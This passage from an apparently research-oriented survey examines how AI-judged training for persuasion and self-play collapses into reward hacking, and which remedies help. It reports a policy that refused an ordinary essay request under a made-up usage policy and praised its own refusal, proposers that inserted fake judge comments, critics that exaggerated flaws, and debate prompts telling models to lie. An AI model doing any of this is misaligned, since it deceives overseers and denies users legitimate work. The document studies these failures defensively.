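| Give the training judge the phrase alone, or added to a weak argument | Score rises more than people's ratings | Score rises no more than people's ratings | No unusual rise | No unusual rise, if the judge receives its full input |
| Correct the judge and train again | Phrase fades or never spreads | Phrase still spreads | Phrase still spreads | Phrase still spreads until someone fixes the fault |

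When rescoring, the researcher should compare gains rather than raw scores, because a stricter judge may mark everything lower. If the training judge's average rises from 3.0 to 4.5 and the held-out judge's rises only from 2.6 to 2.7, 1.4 of the 1.5 points gained do not appear in the held-out judge's scores.

In the human test, each rater sees an early and a late message for the same situation, in random order and without labels. If people really prefer the late message 60% of the time, about 200 pairs, each judged by a different rater, would usually be enough to tell this from an even split. Someone who reads ten pairs will notice that one message in each contains the same compliment, so the test will no longer be blind.

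Testing the compliment by itself can reveal a flaw in the judge, but not whether that flaw led the agent to use the compliment more. The training logs can help show this. If messages with the compliment scored higher than the others in their groups while its use was spreading, the judge was reinforcing it.

Resuming training with a corrected judge can fail to remove the phrase even if the judge caused it. If 95% of messages contain the phrase, about a third of groups of eight include at least one message without it, so training can reinforce messages that leave it out. At 99.9%, fewer than one group in a hundred does, and the phrase may persist only because the policy almost never produces anything else. Restarting from the original model avoids this problem.

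### Checking what the models receive

A fault in the data can look like a judge's error, since in both cases the reward may rise without any real improvement. This was the central issue in a dispute over *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model using a scorer that has learned human preferences. Wen and colleagues reported that RLHF made models better at convincing people without making the models right more often. In one experiment, the model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice.

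Other researchers later re-ran part of this experiment using the original code. They reproduced the main pattern: reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But they also found that each trained model had one answer, A or B, that it gave about 98% of the time. The starting checkpoint already answered B in 88.5% of cases.

The code cut each story to a few hundred tokens. According to GPT-4o, between 86% and 89% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The scorer received only the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, not the story. Because the policy usually couldn't work out the right answer and the scorer couldn't have recognised it, training could reward little besides a convincing argument.

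The researchers then gave both models the full stories, switched to newer models that could read them in full, and had the policy reason before answering. During training, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% along with the reward. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the policy failed to learn the task, but the fall in accuracy also depended on the older model or the original prompts. The researchers re-ran only one of the experiments and did not repeat the study with human evaluators.

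Wen and colleagues replied that the flawed scoring was part of the design. They had withheld the story to imitate human evaluators who have no time to check a long text, and they pointed out that training software often truncates its inputs. They still described the deception as unintended because they had neither prompted the model to deceive people nor explicitly rewarded it for doing so, but they accepted that others might define "unintended" differently.

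Whichever side is right about intent, neither a more capable judge nor a held-out judge with the same inputs would have helped, because a judge can't check an argument against a story it never receives. Before running any of the four tests, someone should therefore read a few complete prompts exactly as the persuader and the judge receive them, and count how many reach the length limit.

### Collapse in games without a judge

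Self-play can narrow behaviour even when fixed rules decide who wins. In *Breaking the Impasse*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained models on three such games. In Don't Say It, each player tries to make the other say a secret word. In Negotiation, the players trade five resources that each player values differently. In Two Dollar, they divide a sum of money under secret instructions. One model plays both sides and receives 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

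The researchers tracked *match entropy*, the entropy of the split between wins, draws and losses, on a scale from 0 to 1. If 97% of games were draws and the rest were split evenly between wins and losses, match entropy would be 0.14. Under three existing training methods, including a version of GRPO, it soon fell to near zero and learning stalled.

The researchers also compared the messages by embedding similarity, because predictable results don't prove that the messages were uniform. Two players could argue differently every time and still always draw. Agents trained with existing methods produced messages that were more alike than those of agents trained with DEPT, the researchers' own method. The comparison did not include the untrained model.

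The uniform play was probably not the best strategy available. In Negotiation, the agents' win rate against a fixed outside opponent, Gemini 2.0, fell while their training reward and the length of their games improved. Under the same rules, DEPT won 32.4% of Negotiation games against three outside opponents, compared with 20.7% for the best existing method. These figures are for the smaller of two models, which has 4 billion parameters. But a win rate counts draws as failures, so it would also fall if an agent had learned to force draws. An average result that included draws would be better evidence.

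DEPT changes how training calculates advantages. It keeps a fast and a slow running average of results, b(fast) and b(slow), and intervenes when the two agree and match entropy H is low. The strength of the intervention is

λ = (1 − tanh |b(fast) − b(slow)|) × √(1 − H)

With equal averages and an entropy of 0.14, λ is 0.93. As λ approaches 1, training compares the most common result with the highest value the fast average has reached, and any other result with the lowest. Suppose nearly every game is a draw and the fast average has ranged from −0.6 to 0.2. When λ is 1, a draw has an advantage of −0.2 and a rare win has +1.6, so the policy moves away from its usual play. Without the intervention, a draw's advantage would be close to zero.

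When a persuasion game uses both self-play and a judge, either could be the reason the messages became less varied. The simplest way to separate their effects is to keep the judge and replace the copy of the persuader with several fixed opponents from other model families. If the messages become varied again, self-play was at least part of the cause.

### A check that the judge never sees

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) studied self-play with a judge and could attribute the failure to the judge's reward. Qwen3-4B answered school mathematics problems and then judged its own answers without access to the correct ones. In each of two rounds, it answered 128 questions four times each. Zhou trained it with direct preference optimization, which makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones, and used the answers it had accepted as judge as the preferred ones.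 The model answered in a short format with its usual reasoning turned off, which kept its accuracy at about 20%.

A separate program compared each final answer with the correct one. The judge never received the results of this *hidden anchor*, and training did not use them. The table gives the results on 1,319 test questions. The figures after training are averages over three runs.

| | Before training | After training |
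|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge accepted | 71.6% | 93.8% |
| Answers that were correct | 20.9% | 20.2% |
| Gap | about 51 points | about 74 points |

Most of the gap was there from the start, because the untrained judge was already very lenient. Training added about 23 points. If a is the share of correct answers, f the judge's false-positive rate and m the share of correct answers it rejects,

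gap = (1 − a) × f − a × m

Before training, the gap was 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036, or 0.507. It can never exceed 1 − a, the share of the policy's answers that are wrong, so it must be small when the policy is usually right. When Zhou allowed the model to reason, it started with an accuracy of 84%, and the gap after training was only 8.6 points. This fits what Lyu and colleagues found, which is that policies exploited judges on hard problems.

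The judge was the same model as the policy, so training might have made it more lenient without changing the answers. To rule this out, Zhou had the original, frozen judge score wrong answers to a sample of 128 questions, from before and after training. It accepted 65% of the wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from after, so the answers themselves had become more convincing. The answers from after training were shorter on average and neatly laid out, but their arithmetic was wrong.

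Zhou then repeated the training with the same data and method, but rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones. The judge's acceptance rate stayed flat and accuracy rose by about three points. With the judge's verdict as the reward, acceptance had risen by 14 points and accuracy hadn't improved. Only the reward differed, so neither self-play nor the training code alone can explain the earlier rise in acceptance.

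Correcting the judge also prevented the problem. Telling it to recompute the answer before grading did little, and it still accepted 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer first and accept only a match, it accepted 1.2%. Zhou also had the judge solve each problem without seeing the policy's answer, and used the resulting verdicts as the reward in new training runs. That judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The new runs started from the original model, so they don't show whether the correction could repair a policy that had already learned to fool the judge.

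When Zhou used Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge in five runs that differed only in random seed, acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points in three runs, while the other two stayed clean, with no rise. A single clean run after correcting the judge would therefore have been weak evidence that the judge was the cause. Zhou did three runs with a corrected judge, and all stayed clean, including two whose seeds had produced inflated verdicts under the original judge. If the correction had no effect and each run had a 40% chance of staying clean, all three would stay clean about 6% of the time (0.4³).

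Another experiment involved no training. A small model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems and, acting as judge, picked the one it rated best. As the number of programs to choose from grew from 1 to 16, the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the true success rate grew from 20 to 59 percentage points, while the true success rate rose only from 27% to 29%.

A researcher can test a persuasion judge with little compute by sampling 16 messages per situation from an early checkpoint and having the judge choose its favourite. If 10% of the messages contain a compliment but 40% of the favourites do, the judge prefers messages with compliments, and neither self-play nor a bug in the training code can explain the difference. Human ratings of the same messages would show whether the preference is a mistake.

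Zhou's main results come from school mathematics and a deliberately weakened model, and the policy learned many kinds of convincing wrong answers instead of one phrase. The experiments are therefore most useful as an example of how to trace a rising score to the judge.

### Hidden checks for persuasion

Most persuasion games have no answer key, so the hidden check has to measure something else the designer cares about. It should not depend on the judge, and it must not influence training. If the researcher uses the check to choose the best checkpoint, it starts to act as a second reward.

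If the aim is to persuade people, the most direct check is how people respond. The researcher subtracts the rise in people's average rating from the rise in the judge's, as with the excess effect of a single cue. If people's decisions matter more than their opinions, the researcher can replace the rating with what people did, such as whether they opened the gate.

If the aim is to win against other models, researchers can check the persuader's game results against listeners or opponents that were not used in its training. Werewolf matches between players running on Gemini provided this check for the Stackelberg Speaker.

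The designer can also build a known fact into the game. Suppose half of the travellers carry a genuine letter from the healer and half carry nothing, and the judge isn't told which. Before training, the judge passes 70% of travellers with a letter and 20% of those without. Afterwards, it passes 95% and 93%. The overall pass rate rises from 45% to 94%, but the difference between the two groups shrinks from 50 points to 2, so a traveller's success barely depends on having a letter. Similarly, the difference between how often Zhou's training judge accepted right and wrong answers fell from 31 points to 6.

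This check reveals a problem only if the designer wants the gate to stay shut to travellers without a letter. In a game that rewards bluffing, the same numbers could mean the persuader has become very good at it.

### How far to trust a held-out judge

A held-out judge costs far less than a panel of people, but it may make the same mistakes as the training judge. Zhou had several judges score the trained policy's wrong answers. The table shows how many wrong answers each judge accepted in one of the three runs.

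| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the training judge) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

Accuracy hadn't changed, but scores from every held-out judge would have shown an improvement. Requiring three judges to agree barely helped, because the wrong answers they all accepted were almost as numerous as those Llama accepted alone. If their errors had been independent, all three would have accepted only about 47% of the wrong answers. When Zhou trained a policy against all three at once, the share of its wrong answers that the held-out Qwen3-14B accepted rose from 56% to 85%.

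A held-out judge can even give high scores to a policy that has collapsed. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as a "gold-standard" judge. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges on its scores, which ranged from 0 to 9, and used those smaller judges to reward policies learning to follow general instructions. The gold-standard judge also evaluated those policies.

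Some of the small judges gave a score immediately. Policies trained against them eventually earned almost the maximum score from the training judge while their scores from the gold-standard judge fell, so the held-out check worked. Other small judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a score. When policies were trained against these, their scores from both the training judge and the gold-standard judge rose, which looked like real progress.

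Liu and colleagues then read the outputs. One policy, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, had learned to refuse the user's request, insert a fake marker for the end of its response, and add a note praising the refusal. It also made up a usage policy that banned the request. When a user asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, it claimed the rules forbade writing essays. It did this consistently across the 100 examples the researchers inspected. They rewrote the gold-standard judge's instructions several times to counter the trick, but the judge still failed to detect it.

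The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge in a separate public benchmark. GPT-4.1 chose the policy's outputs over those of Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons. It was not used in the training, though it comes from the same company as gpt-oss-120b.

The small reasoning judges used in training were not independent of the gold-standard judge, because they had learned from its written reasoning. When the researchers trained reasoning judges on its scores alone, the gold-standard judge again gave low scores to the resulting policies. Ordinary agreement would not have predicted this difference, since the 4-billion-parameter judge's agreement with the gold-standard judge, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.86 with the copied reasoning and 0.85 without it.

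Disagreement from a held-out judge is therefore more informative than agreement. Suppose a researcher thinks the late messages are as likely to be better as the training judge is to be wrong. The held-out judge would confirm a real improvement 90% of the time and expose an error 60% of the time. A finding of no improvement would then raise the probability of an error from 50% to 86%, while a finding of improvement would lower it only to 31%. If the held-out judge were closely related to the training judge and exposed just 20% of errors, a finding of improvement would lower the probability only to 47%.

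Changing the judge made less difference in *Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained small models to act for a user, for example in a negotiation, without revealing private information or giving in to manipulation. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored the models during training, and the related DeepSeek-V4-Pro did the main evaluation. When the researchers replaced the evaluator with Claude Haiku 4.5, the scores shifted but the models kept the same ranking on both kinds of task.

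The stable ranking means that the comparison did not depend on one company's judge, but judges that share an error could also have produced the same ranking. Other evidence is more reassuring. On the manipulation tasks, a program checked whether the agent had chosen the correct option, and Llama-3.1-8B's share of correct choices rose from 58.6% to 71.3%. Four people also rated 120 cases, and their ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.74 to 0.93, depending on the measure.

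Huang and colleagues examined the replies and found that one gain was partly misleading. A judge had scored how well the evidence supported each reason an agent gave, and the average score rose sharply with training. It rose partly because agents gave fewer reasons, leaving out the weaker ones. A new judge would probably not have exposed this, because short lists would still have tended to score higher under the same scoring rule.

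## Changing the judge or the game to prevent collapse

If the tests trace the traveller's compliment to the judge, the obvious remedy is to fix the judge. Retraining on truncated answers worked for openers such as "Thought Process:", and it took little work because nobody had to rate the examples. A persuasion judge would need human ratings for each new kind of message. Most other remedies leave the judge as it is and change the game.

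### Training against a critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) added an opponent that tells the judge what is wrong with each answer. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts supply the reward. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen and could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The model being trained started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so a weaker model judged a stronger one for most of training.

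The policy played both the proposer, which wrote a solution, and the critic, which read the solution and wrote a critique of up to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The judge read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The proposer earned r, the share of votes in its favor, and the critic earned 1 − r, so six votes for the proposer gave them 0.75 and 0.25. In the baseline runs, the judge saw only the solution. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress, except in one comparison run that trained on them directly.

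In the baseline runs, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The proposer had learned, without anyone seeding the tactic, to insert comments written as if they came from the judge or the critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained these comments, and by 60% almost all of them did. The judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and its checks became superficial.

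Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong answers the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and right answers it rejects. Suppose a judge sees 50 right and 50 wrong answers. If it accepts 40 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones, its MCC is 0.60. If it later accepts 49 of the right ones and 45 of the wrong ones, its MCC is 0.17. MCC fell steadily in the baseline runs and stayed stable for much longer in the runs with a critic.

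Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap (2.1 of 4.7 points). The comparison covers four runs with a critic, three without and one trained on the correct answers. The researchers estimated a 99.9% probability that training with a critic had the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent.

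They give more weight to what happened after the peak, because a designer without an answer key can't see where the peak is and so can't stop there. With a critic, accuracy stayed close to its best level, while the baseline's declined.

Debate training was slower because it needed a learning rate four times lower and only about half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. Changes that needed less compute didn't work. In preliminary experiments, untrained critics gave results similar to or worse than having no critic. Having the judge compare two solutions side by side led to faster reward hacking than having it judge one. Requiring short numbered steps made accuracy peak lower and then fall faster than in the baseline.

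### When the critic fools the judge

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In preliminary runs without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that accuracy collapsed in such runs, in a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Even with a limit, the critic used bold type and capital letters and insisted that solutions contained a catastrophic flaw. Some versions of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but it rarely did so by late in training.

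Brown-Cohen and Kenton can tolerate some of this because they discard the critic after training and keep only the proposer's solutions. But the word limit may also prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error.

Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar experiment by another team, in which the proposer also became more accurate but the critic exploited a weak judge with spurious critiques. They note that the other team's model could already solve most of its problems, and that the team had limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens. In both experiments, the proposer improved while the critic learned to mislead. It is uncertain how long the proposer can keep improving under these conditions. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), a mathematical analysis, shows that a few judging errors can cause a large error in what a model learns from debate.

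More rounds of argument are not a dependable defence. Kenton and colleagues found no benefit from letting the proposer reply when the judge had its normal abilities. The rebuttal did help when they weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to 50 words, and accuracy then nearly matched that of the normal judge without a rebuttal. Experiments without training gave mixed results. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the accuracy of weaker judges such as GPT-3.5-Turbo fell significantly after two rounds. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. There, a critic helped only if it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

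A rival at the gate could read the traveller's message and point out that a compliment is no reason to open. That should lower the compliment's score. But a rival that earns more when the gate stays shut also has a reason to call the healer's letter a forgery. The judge can't inspect the seal, whereas a mathematics judge can at least try to redo the calculation. Kenton and colleagues warn that judges may find it much harder to tell sound arguments from merely plausible ones where no objective answer exists.

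The rival would also change what the score measures, because a message that survives an attack may differ from one that persuades a gatekeeper who hears only the traveller. If the real task has no rival, the designer would need to test the trained traveller without one.

### Replacing the score with votes

*From RLVR to RLSVR* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents SpyRL, a method that removes the outside judge. It turns a writing task into a game for five players, all copies of the model in training. Four receive the full source text, and the fifth, the spy, receives a version with part of the text masked (20% for summaries and stories). All five write their piece, read everyone's work and vote on who the spy is.

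A voter earns 1 for naming the spy and 0 otherwise, which software can check because the game assigned the role. The writers' rewards depend on the votes they receive. If m(u) is the number of votes against the spy, m(j) the number against another player j, and m̄ the average for the four players who are not spies,

spy's reward = −β × (m(u) − m̄)

player j's reward = (β/4) × (m(u) − m̄) − λ × (m(j) − m̄)

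where β and λ set the strength of the two effects. Suppose that four travellers have read the healer's whole letter and one has read a copy with lines missing. The spy gets three votes, one honest traveller gets two and the others get none. With β and λ at 1, m̄ is 0.5 and the spy's reward is −2.5. The traveller with two votes gets −0.875, and the other three get 1.125 each.

This removes the fixed judge, but the writers' rewards still depend on a model's opinions. The published algorithm labels these rewards non-verifiable. If voters trust any message that opens with "Having read the letter with care", writers will gain from using that phrase.

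SpyRL creates some resistance to such phrases because the voters learn too. The spy can copy a phrase as easily as any other player, and voters who rely on it then stop finding the spy and lose reward. A frozen judge doesn't adapt in this way. With frozen voters, accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose only from 68.2% to 72.3%, compared with 79.5% when voters and writers took turns learning. But a phrase that every player uses doesn't affect who gets the votes, so the writers have little incentive to drop it.

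Ten doctoral students ranked stories for 400 prompts without knowing which model had written them. On two sets of prompts, they ranked the trained 4-billion-parameter model above its untrained version 80% and 85% of the time. The researchers also trained a policy on GPT-4o's rubric scores, which cost about $900 in judging. SpyRL won 48% to 49% of comparisons with that policy, so it did about as well without an outside judge in training. GPT-4o also judged these comparisons, which may have favoured the policy trained on its scores.

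Spies and the other players face tasks of different difficulty, so training has to compare each player's reward with the usual reward for its role. Training with this correction raised the model's average accuracy on seven reasoning benchmarks from 41.4% to 50.4%, while training without it lowered accuracy to 37.5%.

A more basic problem for persuasion is that the votes reward messages that seem to come from someone with full information. A traveller could repeat every detail of the letter and still give the gatekeeper a poor argument, while a good short plea might look like the spy wrote it.

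### Keeping several strategies in play

Another approach accepts the judge's verdicts but stops any one kind of strategy from replacing the others. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach in DebateQD. QD stands for quality-diversity, a type of search that looks for the best solution in each of several categories instead of the best overall.

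The system evolves prompts and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. It starts with 35 short instructions for a debater, five in each of seven families: rationality, social proof, authority, liking, emotional appeal, deception and inept persuasion. Two debaters read a story and argue for different answers to a question about it, and a judge who hasn't seen the story picks a winner. Each pair of strategies debates in four arrangements, so that each strategy argues both the correct and the incorrect answer and speaks both first and second.

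Each strategy gets an Elo rating from the results. Within each family, the lower-rated half drops out and a model writes new variants of the survivors. This repeats for 20 generations. As a control, the inept family loses its best members each time instead.

After evolution, the strategies in the six ordinary families had a mean rating of 544, compared with 412 for strategies a model wrote in a single batch from examples. They were also more varied, with an average embedding distance of 0.366 compared with 0.296. The gain in variety is less certain than the gain in rating, because embedding distance did worse than several other measures in the comparison by Su and colleagues.

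In one set of results, higher-rated strategies led the judge to the correct answer more often, with a correlation of 0.89. That figure includes the deliberately bad family, which probably makes the relationship look stronger than it is among serious strategies. In an example run, rationality led for most of the 20 generations, but deception overtook it in the last two. The deception family's original prompts included "You lie" and "You invent data". Reedi and colleagues conclude that nobody should optimise for persuasion alone.

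Requiring variety didn't make the judge's score valid in this system, because the same judge ranked every family. The inept strategies survived all 20 generations with ratings below 300, which shows that a quota can preserve a strategy regardless of its merit. If the designer of the gate game reserved places for letters, pleas and flattery, the judge might select the best forged letter, the saddest invented story and the emptiest compliment. These messages would be diverse, but all three would exploit the judge's errors. Each family could also collapse to a single phrase.

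A quota is still useful for exploration because it keeps the traveller writing some honest letters, which training can reinforce if someone later corrects the judge.

### Blocking phrases, penalising repetition and limiting drift

Simpler measures keep the same judge and game. The case below for some of them relies on calculations and on experiments that had other aims, though direct tests may exist.

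Blocking a known phrase takes one line of code, but in all four of Lyu and colleagues' runs with a blocked pattern, the policy exploited another one. If "a gatekeeper as wise as you" were blocked, the traveller at the gate could write "anyone of your judgement" instead. Blocking is most useful for strings that could never deserve credit, such as a blank message.

A penalty on repetition doesn't require the designer to know the phrase in advance. Suppose the compliment scores 4.5 and other messages, all different, score 3.0. The penalty subtracts c times the share p of messages that use the same tactic. The compliment stops spreading when

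4.5 − c × p = 3.0

That happens at a share of 75% when c is 2 and 50% when c is 3. The penalty therefore limits how common the compliment becomes but does not correct the judge's error. It would limit an honest letter in the same way if the letter were the best message. Counting repeats only between different gatekeepers would let the traveller settle on one good answer for each. The software would also have to group messages by meaning.

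Limiting drift means subtracting β times the KL divergence from the starting policy. In the idealised case, where training finds the best balance between score and drift,

final odds of the phrase = starting odds × e^(score lead / β)

The phrase that starts in 2% of messages and scores 0.9, against 0.3 for everything else, ends up in 89% of messages when β is 0.1 and in 13% when β is 0.3. A good argument with the same starting share and score advantage would be limited just as much, so this measure also gives up some learning for safety.

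Many training runs include such a penalty, but including one doesn't guarantee protection. The model that filled its summaries with random numbers was trained with one. SpyRL uses a small penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001, but its published ablations don't isolate the penalty's effect. A designer would have to compare several penalty strengths in the actual game.

Penalties for specific bad tactics, like those in the courtroom, are more selective, but they apply only to tactics that the designer lists and the auditor recognises.

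### More judges and fresh human ratings

Rotating the judge helps if the judges make different mistakes. Suppose one judge passes the compliment 90% of the time, two others pass it 10% of the time, and all three pass other messages 30% of the time. Rotation gives the compliment an average pass rate of 37%, so its lead over other messages shrinks from 60 points to 7. In the idealised calculation, the compliment would then take about 1,100 steps instead of 130 to rise from 2% to 98% of messages. If all three judges passed the compliment 90% of the time, rotation would not reduce its lead.

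Requiring all three judges to approve would let the compliment through at most 10% of the time, but it would also reject good messages. If each judge independently approved a good letter 80% of the time, all three would approve it only 51% of the time.

The available experiments with multiple judges are discouraging. When Zhou trained a policy against three judges at once, its wrong answers still became more convincing to a fourth. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested panels of three to seven judges on debates about science and technology, without any training. Weighted voting raised the accuracy of human panels from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no arrangement significantly improved the accuracy of model panels, even with more judges. When similar models discussed a case, judges in the minority gave up right answers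 more often than they corrected wrong ones. More diverse panels reversed this pattern, which is some reason to choose judges from different model families.

Fresh human ratings bring in information that the models may lack. Every 25 steps, the designer could take 30 of the traveller's current messages with its most common tactic and 30 without it, and have ten people rate each message. If the ratings are independent and have a standard deviation of 1.2, the 600 ratings would give the difference between the two sets to within about 0.2 points. The designer could compare this with the difference in the judge's scores to see whether the judge overrates the tactic. Over 300 steps, people would give 7,200 ratings, which would take 40 hours at 20 seconds each, while the judge would score 76,800 messages. The designer could then retrain the judge on most of the human ratings and keep the rest for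 checking results.

The remedies compare as follows for the gate game.

| Change | Evidence | Main cost | Remaining risk at the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | Mathematics training: accuracy stayed near its peak | Slower training, limits on the critic | The rival calls a real letter a forgery |
| Votes on a hidden role | Training on summaries, stories and mathematics | Five writers per game, careful balancing | Votes reward full information over persuasion |
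| Quota of strategies | Evolved prompts, no change to parameters | Repeated tournaments | Each family keeps its own trick |
| Blocked phrase | Four mathematics runs: another pattern spread | Very low | The compliment returns in other words |
| Repetition penalty | Calculation | Grouping messages by meaning | The compliment stays, at a lower share |
| Drift limit | Common in training, but its effect is unclear here | Slower useful learning | A weak limit lets the compliment through |
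| Tactic penalty | Courtroom training: fewer misaligned tactics | An auditor for every conversation | Flattery goes unpunished if it isn't listed |
| Several judges | Mathematics training: a held-out judge was still fooled | Several scores per message | All the judges like compliments |
| Fresh human ratings | Indirect, from retraining a mathematics judge | Raters throughout training | People rate a message highly but don't act on it |

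If the traveller is meant to persuade people, most of the budget should go to fresh ratings from people, because every other change in the table still relies on a model's opinion or on a rule that the designer wrote in advance. A moderate drift limit would work well alongside these ratings, since it slows the spread of a new phrase and gives raters time to see it.
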